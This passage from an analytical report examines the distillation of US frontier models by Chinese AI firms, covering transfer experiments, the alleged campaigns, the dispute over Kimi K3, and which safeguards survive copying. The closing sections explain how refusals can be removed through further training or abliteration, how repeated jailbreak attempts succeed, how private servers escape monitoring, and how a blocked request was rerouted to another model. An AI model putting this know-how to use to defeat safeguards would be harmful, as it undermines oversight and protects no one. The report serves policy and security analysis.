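Training on long traces raised the largest student's score by almost 14 points but lowered the 1.5-billion-weight student's by about 7. The smallest students also learned more from a weak teacher than from a strong one. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the necessary mathematical knowledge, because a small model specialised in mathematics was much less affected. Training on a mixture of one long trace to four short solutions gave the 3-billion-weight student a score of 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

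A gap in ability between teacher and student can therefore make distillation less effective, but weak teachers are not preferable in general. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that when one teacher is much better than another at a task, its students usually do better too. On some tasks, students performed worse after distillation than before it, regardless of the teacher.

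Which capabilities transfer also depends on the teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained one tiny model three times, with the same recipe but a different teacher each time. The student of a reasoning model wrote the best summaries, scoring 75.1. Another student scored lower on summaries, at 71.0, but did best on classification, with 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two.

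The bottom rows of the table matter most for the security question, because a company that wants to compete with a frontier developer would train a student much larger than 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly 90 times as many as the largest Qwen student here. No public experiment of this kind uses a student near that size. The trend suggests that a large one could absorb much more from a frontier model's reasoning, although it also has less left to learn.

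### Long tasks with tools

Closed models are most valuable for agentic work, in which a model uses a computer through many steps. Transfer is also least predictable for this kind of work. Yang and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, compared four teachers on the same 8,100 tasks. They kept only successful trajectories, held the tools, students and training method constant, and tested the students on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. The last column gives the share of the teacher's actions that it took after looking at the relevant file or folder.

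| Teacher | Teacher's score | 8-billion-weight student | 32-billion-weight student | Actions after a relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Claude performed best on the tasks but was the worst teacher for other models. It finished in 3.8 turns on average and rarely looked at a file before changing it, while DeepSeek's model took 7.3 turns and kept checking. A strong model can often skip the check, but a weaker student that copies this shortcut has no way to detect its mistakes.

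Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers hid DeepSeek's checking steps during training, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. In a more careful comparison, hiding relevant checks lowered the score by 3.4 points, while hiding the same number of random turns lowered it by 1.5. A student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts scored 16.1%, slightly better than the one trained on 8,100 of Claude's successful attempts.

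Claude's shorter trajectories gave its students only about half as many turns to learn from, which complicates the comparison. To test whether length alone explained the results, Yang and colleagues trained students on the longest and the shortest of DeepSeek's successful attempts, and those trained on the longest did slightly worse. They did not report results from telling Claude to check its work at every step, which a determined copier would surely try.

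Lambert reports a similar pattern in open projects that train reasoning models. They have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. If that is generally true, the number of exchanges with a frontier model is a poor measure of how much ability has been transferred, and a developer may get equally good training data from an open model without using false accounts.

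### Which abilities transfer?

The results below, converted to shares of the gap, come from the experiments that give scores for both models, before and after training. The starting score on the terminal tasks is an estimate based on Yang and colleagues' statement that their best 32-billion-weight student improved sevenfold to 24.3%.

| Task | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
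| Handwritten digits, full probabilities (errors; Hinton and colleagues) | 146 | 74 | 67 | 91% |
| Competition mathematics, with extra thinking time (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 26.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 90% |
| Factual questions, after similar questions (Gudibande and colleagues) | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Factual questions, after general conversations (Gudibande and colleagues) | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
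| Terminal tasks, DeepSeek as teacher (Yang and colleagues) | about 3.5 | 20.6 | 39.3 | about 48% |
| Terminal tasks, Claude as teacher (Yang and colleagues) | about 3.5 | 15.5 | 69.4 | about 18% |

Style transfers almost completely, as do narrow skills for which the copier has many examples. The habit of reasoning at length does too, if the student model already knows the subject. Broad factual knowledge transfers badly because each fact needs its own example. Reliability over many steps is also hard to copy, since a student trained on records of successful work doesn't learn to recover from mistakes that only it makes.

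Some narrow skills transfer without any training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares a teacher's attempts at a task with a student's and turns the differences into written instructions for the student. This closed 83–89% of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet tasks, 85–95% on household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, and 75–88% on chess puzzles. The method doesn't require access to the student's weights, so the student can itself be a closed model.

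But a copy can score well on the copied task and still be much less useful than the original. *StepGap* (2026) describes a checker that looks for missing evidence in a chain of reasoning. A student model with 7 billion weights kept 87% of its teacher's score after two hours of training and $8 of API use. When the researchers used each model as a checker to help train another model, the student produced only about half the improvement that the teacher did.

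Benchmarks exaggerate transfer because a copier concentrates on the tasks they measure. Suppose a teacher model scores 90 on everything and a student scores 50, and distillation lifts the student to 85 on the kinds of task the copier collected and to 55 on everything else. A benchmark made up of the first kind shows that the student has closed 88% of the gap. If those tasks are only a fifth of what users ask for, the student averages 61 in use and has closed 28%. Open models fall further behind on some private tests, which is consistent with this explanation, though tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

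Transfer isn't always narrow. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during a model's initial training and found that it improved results on unfamiliar text more easily than on text like the training data. With one small teacher, the student got 0.3% worse on familiar text and 1.6% better on unfamiliar text. In that setting, the developer controls both models from the start, which a customer of a closed model does not. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which trained students to answer questions from several pieces of evidence, also found that the same data can affect scores on the trained task and on related tasks differently, so a copier has to measure both.

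Most of these experiments also end before the further training that a commercial developer would do. Lambert describes distillation as a way to start a model off in a new domain, such as research-level physics, using about a million prompts with good answers. Developers then do a long period of filtering and reinforcement learning, which can take the student past its teacher. He thinks distillation's share of the final result is shrinking now that developers have expanded reinforcement learning. This is an expert's estimate, made without access to the Chinese companies' training records. It is consistent with the results of Sun and colleagues, who found that imitation levelled off at about 65% and that models that had practised on their own went higher.

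## What do the campaigns disclosed since 2024 show?

Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have between them accused eight Chinese companies of training models on answers from closed American models. The evidence that these companies collected answers in bulk is fairly good, although the accusers have published little of it. The evidence on how much the answers improved the Chinese models is poor, and estimates of their contribution range from small to "the critical core" of Chinese development.

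### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI made the first accusation in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, telling the Financial Times that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. That June, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported in *Здається, DeepSeek пограбував Google Gemini, щоб навчити свою найновішу ШІ-модель* that Microsoft had noticed in late 2024 that large amounts of data were leaving through OpenAI developer accounts. OpenAI believed the accounts might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated, but neither has published the account records.

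Outsiders could only study how DeepSeek's models behaved. In December 2024, developers noticed that its V3 model often called itself ChatGPT. After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, a developer named Sam Paech found that the new version favoured the same words and expressions as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another developer thought its reasoning traces read like Gemini's. These resemblances are weak evidence, because the web is now full of chatbot text, and a company that trains on the web picks some of it up without using the chatbots itself. Nathan Lambert still thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained on Gemini's answers, since it was short of chips and had plenty of money.

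A year later, in a memo of 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. It said the employees had also written code to collect answers automatically, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Google published its own report on distillation at about the same time and also described attempts by Chinese laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*.

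### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has given much more detail than anyone else. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, almost four fifths of them to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses and the data attached to each request, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It also said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, that the data on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans. An outsider could quickly check evidence this specific, but Anthropic has not released it.

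The accusation against Alibaba came in June, in a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee shortly before a hearing on AI. Euronext reports that the letter cited almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 September, Anthropic published much larger totals. Every total is a minimum, and the daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day | Disclosed |
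|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | not stated | | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | not stated | | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not stated | | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | September 2026 |
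| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | September 2026 |

The five September totals add up to about 190 million, which is presumably the source of the "nearly 200 million" in later press reports. Adding Alibaba's June total would count some exchanges twice because the periods overlap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington think tank concerned with technological competition, describes the February and June counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. The September counts are also unverified allegations by the provider. Alibaba did not immediately respond to them, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

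Anthropic also accused two companies without giving totals. It said SenseTime had paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. It also said MiniMax had set up a shell company that resold access only to American models, and inferred that the shell company was meant to collect customers' exchanges with them.

### What the exchanges were for

The figure of 190 million exchanges is not a count of training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training, but the customers' questions determined what the data contained.

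DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools. That may be why Anthropic counted 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July as in its entire February disclosure. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba extracted reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models, but it also used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant, to build training infrastructure and research architectures. Such help can speed up a laboratory's work even without distillation.

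Xiaomi, a phone maker with its own MiMo models, allegedly replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude. Anthropic suspects that the free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was meant partly to attract those users, since most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending.

Anthropic does not explain how it knows which Chinese models the answers went into. A plausible explanation is that several of these companies used Claude to write or run parts of their training software, which let Anthropic see what they were doing. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor its training runs.

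The most worrying campaign for security was a small one by Zhipu. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. If Anthropic is right, this campaign targeted hacking ability in particular, rather than general skill that also helps with hacking.

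The forwarding also sent other people's secrets to an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Beijing is unlikely to have ordered Moonshot and DeepSeek to take such a risk. This is some evidence that the Chinese government did not run these campaigns, though it could still have known about them.

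### Checking the American advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and lists the American models that each company used. The agencies' accusations carry more weight than a competitor's because the agencies had access to material that the public has not seen and do not sell models.

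But the advisory contains no logs, and its timeline, one of the few points that outsiders can check, fits poorly with DeepSeek's release dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Model on the advisory's list | Released | Before R1's first release? | Before July 2025? |
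|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025. OpenAI has not used the names as listed.

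So most of the listed models cannot have helped to train the original R1, and at least three did not exist in mid-2025, however the list is read. The list could be right and only the end date wrong if the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 series, because DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times up to V3.2 that December. The agencies also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, which came out a few weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. That could be right if they meant MiniMax's December update to M2. The agencies do not appear to have issued a correction.

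These may be drafting errors, and they don't disprove the campaigns, but they are a reason to be less confident in the other details, nearly all of which readers have to take on trust. The lists also mix different kinds of conduct. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI releases for free, so nobody needs a false account to use it.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 bases the figure on about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Buying a million answers from another model, at 2,000 tokens each and $25 per million tokens, would have added only about $50,000. The agencies' objection is stronger if they mean that someone else paid to develop the model that gave the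 answers.

Their boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development. They infer this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. The volume of answers shows how much a company wanted them, but in the published experiments, training on more answers did not always produce a better student model.

Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

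### Did Kimi K3 come from Claude?

The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July 2026. Rumours of distillation began almost at once. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied them on 21 July, saying that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and that its gains came from original work on its architecture. He described changes to how information moves between the model's layers, and a new training procedure that he said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as an ordinary one gets from 40 trillion.

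Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 22 July, a day after this denial, that the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios described an internal distillation platform that switched rapidly between means of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips.

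Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers were used to develop K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) made the same criticism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but his department did not explain what these were, according to *Разследване* (Dir.bg), a Bulgarian account of TechCrunch's reporting.

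#### Too little time?

Moonshot had very little time to use Fable before K3 appeared. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off worldwide on 12 June, after the US government restricted it. Fable returned on 1 July, 15 days before K3 came out. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that nobody could collect enough data, train a model on it and release the model in two weeks.

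Hancock is surely right that Fable can't have been the main source of K3's ability. A model with 2.8 trillion weights needs a long initial training run, which Moonshot must have begun well before July. But Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Fable's answers late in its development. At the average rate that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for May to July, 15 days would yield nearly 4 million exchanges. Lambert considers about a million good answers typical for starting a model off in a new domain. Training on the exchanges would take far less time than the initial run.

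Anthropic's own report is a harder problem for the White House. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and says that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, a description it gives to Zhipu's failed attempt to collect hacking solutions. It says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, Anthropic's next tier of model. Yet the agencies' advisory, published the same week, states that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. The government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, perhaps from a cloud provider or an informant, or Anthropic may have chosen not to publish everything it knew. Until one of them explains the difference, the claim about Fable is doubtful. A claim that K3 was trained on Opus data would be much easier to believe, because the alleged campaign against Claude began in May at the latest.

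#### A model that calls itself Claude

The only public evidence from K3's own output is that it sometimes calls itself Claude. A screenshot showed the model introducing itself this way, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Training on Claude's answers would produce this, and training on web pages that quote Claude might too, though probably less often.

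Anthropic's later allegation suggests another explanation. Greenblatt published his analysis before Moonshot released the weights, so the answers came from a service run by Moonshot or a company working with it. If Moonshot was forwarding requests at the time, some of the answers that identified the model as Claude may have come from Claude. Anyone can now rule this out by questioning a downloaded copy of K3, which can't forward requests to another model.

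#### The defence of Moonshot

Lambert thinks that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model shows a laboratory doing the known things well: data, algorithms, architecture, and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Moonshot says that K3's new architecture and training recipe turn computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did. Lambert builds open models himself and had visited Moonshot, where the staff impressed him, so he is well informed and perhaps a little partial.

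Testimony from a critic of K3's release is more persuasive. Li reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and attacked the release for undermining investment in frontier models, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), China's commerce ministry calls the accusations baseless and says they lack "any actual evidence". It cites the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry offers no more evidence for its denial than Kratsios did for his accusation. The Georgetown researchers who published the translation say that the ministry denies the practice while arguing that everyone does it. The two claims are compatible, but the second makes the first less convincing.

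Huang's denial also does not rule out that K3 learned part of its reasoning from Claude, even if a new architecture produced the model's leap in performance. On the public evidence, Claude's answers probably helped to train K3, though K3 was probably not a copy of any American model.

### From Claude to GPT-6 Astra

On 30 September, OpenAI also accused people linked to Moonshot of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It said the campaign began on 1 July and jumped to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, from more than 4,000 users. That is only about four requests per user, which suggests the operators spread their traffic thinly. OpenAI then found a network of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The jump came a week after K3's launch, so most of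 this traffic can only have been for a later model.

In October The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* attributes the report to people with direct knowledge of the matter. The two companies reportedly turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had improved its defences. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support the claim. Still, the unnamed insiders' account is consistent with that of a competitor's security team, which is a different kind of source.

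### Distillation in China's own documents

All the evidence above comes from accusers, unnamed insiders or the models' behaviour. Reuters instead reviewed what Chinese institutions had written about themselves in more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

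In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and building 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training data in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays once for an expensive answer and can then reuse it for training as often as it likes.

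Published papers are the most reliable evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, because the developers reported it themselves. The papers also show that many of them saw nothing to hide. But the projects are small compared with a flagship model, and a paper describing 10,750 examples is weak evidence about a secret campaign involving millions. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

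The documents also contain evidence about the Chinese government's role. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, and eight agencies included support for it in a manufacturing policy in January 2026. None of the documents contains an instruction to companies to distil American models. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, which suggests Beijing had not given them a rule.

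American companies train on other developers' models too. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, according to Dir.bg. This closely parallels the charge against Moonshot, since OpenAI's models are closed and its terms restrict their use for building competitors, though nobody has alleged that Musk's company used tens of thousands of false accounts. The commerce ministry's countercharge also has some basis, since Nvidia used Qwen and Kimi models to make training data and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5. Those Chinese models were free to download, so the comparison supports the claim that distillation is normal but does little to justify covert access to a closed model.

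### How much did distillation matter?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Changes in the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models don't settle the disagreement. SCSP, using Epoch AI's index, puts the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and roughly 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The three agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign had begun by late 2024 and supplied training data for R1, so distillation may have helped narrow the gap. The alleged campaigns spread to more companies during 2025, yet by November the gap had grown again to about 9 points. It was 5 points in a later comparison, with Fable 5 at 163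 and Kimi K3 at 158. The gap did not reliably shrink as distillation increased, though it might have grown faster without any distillation. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from gains due to distillation.

Distillation looks more important for particular skills. The campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and long tasks with tools. Developers teach these skills in the later stages of training, which have become a much larger part of the work since 2024. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of being a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Months later, the advisory accused Z.ai of taking data from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Z.ai did not respond.

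### Safeguards or chips?

If distillation contributes a lot, blocking it should slow Chinese developers down. Reuters reported on 26 November that this had begun to happen. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and Moonshot's development had also slowed.

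New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, and they give operators that already provide such computing 90 days to obtain licences. The limits can therefore explain little of a delay that already existed in November. One source attributed that delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and expects the limits to cause a further delay, perhaps into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

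Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which could push Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027. A source said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, without saying by how much, and that the company had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

The two causes also interact. A laboratory that cannot collect another model's reasoning has to produce its own through reinforcement learning, which takes a great deal of computing. A shortage of either chips or answers from other companies' models therefore makes the other more valuable. Even with perfect information, nobody could say exactly how many months of the slowdown each shortage caused.

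These reports are the best evidence so far that distillation made a real difference, because blocking a minor source of data would hardly delay a flagship model. But they rely on one person per company, and both companies kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, after Anthropic said its new measures had cut the data lost to distillation by 90% to 99%. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said its new design matched models three or four times its size.

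### What evidence would settle the question?

Everyone with direct evidence also has a stake in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that the Chinese companies undercut, the US government is defending its chip policy, and Moonshot faces possible sanctions. Three kinds of evidence would be far more useful than further statements from any of them.

An independent auditor could use the American companies' records to check their counts and their attributions to named employees, and to determine whether Moonshot used Fable, without publishing anything that would help others copy the models.

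The second is a test on K3's weights, which are public. Anthropic could take answers that it sent to the suspected accounts and compare them with similar answers, from the same version of Claude to the same kinds of prompt, that it never sent to anyone. The measure is

D = average of ln q(y | x) for answers sent − average of ln q(y | x) for answers never sent

where q(y | x) is the probability that K3 gives to answer y after prompt x, and the answers in both groups have the same length. If K3 never trained on the answers sent, D should be close to zero. A clearly positive D would be strong evidence that it did. A result near zero would not clear Moonshot, because a company can rewrite answers before training on them, as Zhipu allegedly did.

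Such a test could show that Moonshot used Claude's answers but not how much they helped. Measuring that requires training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the results. Only Moonshot could do this exactly for K3, though others could approximate it with an older open model such as Kimi K2.5. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report does not name the student models or the tests, or give the size of the gains.

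## What could a copied model be used for, and would it keep its safeguards?

A stolen copy of a model's weights can do everything the original can, and it runs without the filters, account checks and monitoring on the developer's service. Training a new model on the original's answers produces a weaker and different model, with whatever safeguards its maker chooses to build. How much either copy adds to the danger depends on the use. In late 2026, a stolen copy of the best model would be much better at hacking than the models anyone can download, but it would add very little to a state's means of surveillance.

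### Keeping and running a copy

Anyone can download Kimi K3, so it is a good measure of what it takes to store a stolen frontier model. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. That is a little over half the size it would be at one byte per weight. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second takes about a day and a half.

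The Kimi K3 file fits in the memory of 24 Nvidia H100 chips, or three servers, with some room left for the text the model is working on. At the early 2025 price of about $200,000 for eight chips, the hardware would cost about $600,000, which a state or a large criminal group could afford. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 don't have to buy the chips, because seven hosting companies offered the model on the day of its release, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. A thief could not openly rent out a stolen Claude, so a stolen model would probably cost more to run than an open one of the same size.

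A distilled student can be much smaller than its teacher. One with 32 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single H100 GPU. It will lack most of the teacher's general ability, but that may not matter to someone who wants it for one narrow task.

Nobody can reliably recall a copied model, whether it was stolen or distilled. Police who seized a thief's servers could not be sure that no other copy existed. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company, which gives it some control over legitimate firms but no way to delete copies of the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" once a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model. A company can switch off a distilled model that runs only on its own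 service, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that other developers may already have trained on the model's answers by then.

### Which safeguards go with the copy?

| Safeguard | Does a thief get it with the weights? | Does a student learn it from the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, but the thief can remove them | Only if the copier keeps refusals in the training data |
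| Filters on requests and answers | No, unless the thief takes the filters too | No, but they can leave gaps in what the student learns |
| Account checks | No | No |
| Monitoring and bans | No | No |

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are the only safeguard that a thief is sure to receive. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. A thief can train the model further on examples of compliance, or use a technique called abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals.

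Even if a thief leaves a model's refusals in place, they protect less without the other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of hacking requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt at a forbidden request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts may attract attention on OpenAI's service, where the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, but nobody monitors them on a private server. When DeepSeek's open V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

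By contrast, a student model trained on a teacher model's answers may not learn the teacher's refusals. A copier collecting good code has no use for refusals, and if the copier discards them, the student's training data will contain no examples of them. Just Security also cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken the refusals a student already had. Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards is therefore plausible, though the company published no tests to support it. A copier can also train the student to refuse harmful requests, with or without using the teacher's answers.

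Filters on the teacher's service can still limit the student, because a blocked request yields no training example. Fable's safeguards thwarted Zhipu's attempt to collect solutions to hacking puzzles. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other work. Blocked requests may have left gaps in K3's training data, but Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking.

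Some of the argument about guardrails concerns politics rather than danger. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios said that distillation can strip out the guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The developer of the new model decides what replaces them. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

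### Do the Chinese models refuse harmful requests?

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters on DeepSeek's service didn't affect the result. The result is therefore a fair guide to how the model would behave for someone who downloads it.

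Open release alone does not explain the difference, because the American group included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, and TechRepublic gives a range of only 5–12% for the American models. OpenAI seems to have trained gpt-oss to refuse more firmly, although a user with the weights could undo that training.

CAISI's July 2026 results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were mixed. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software over as many as 300 turns. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 refused more often than the other Chinese models and much less often than the American ones, which CAISI tested with their filters on.

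UK AISI and CAISI got a similar result with Kimi K3 that month. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or from attacking a simulated network.

Security staff also build attacks to test their own systems, so a model's willingness to do such work is not necessarily a defect. Their requests can look the same as an attacker's, so Anthropic checks who users are before giving them access to Mythos. Those checks don't apply to a copy, and a trained refusal is a poor substitute because the model cannot verify the user's stated purpose.

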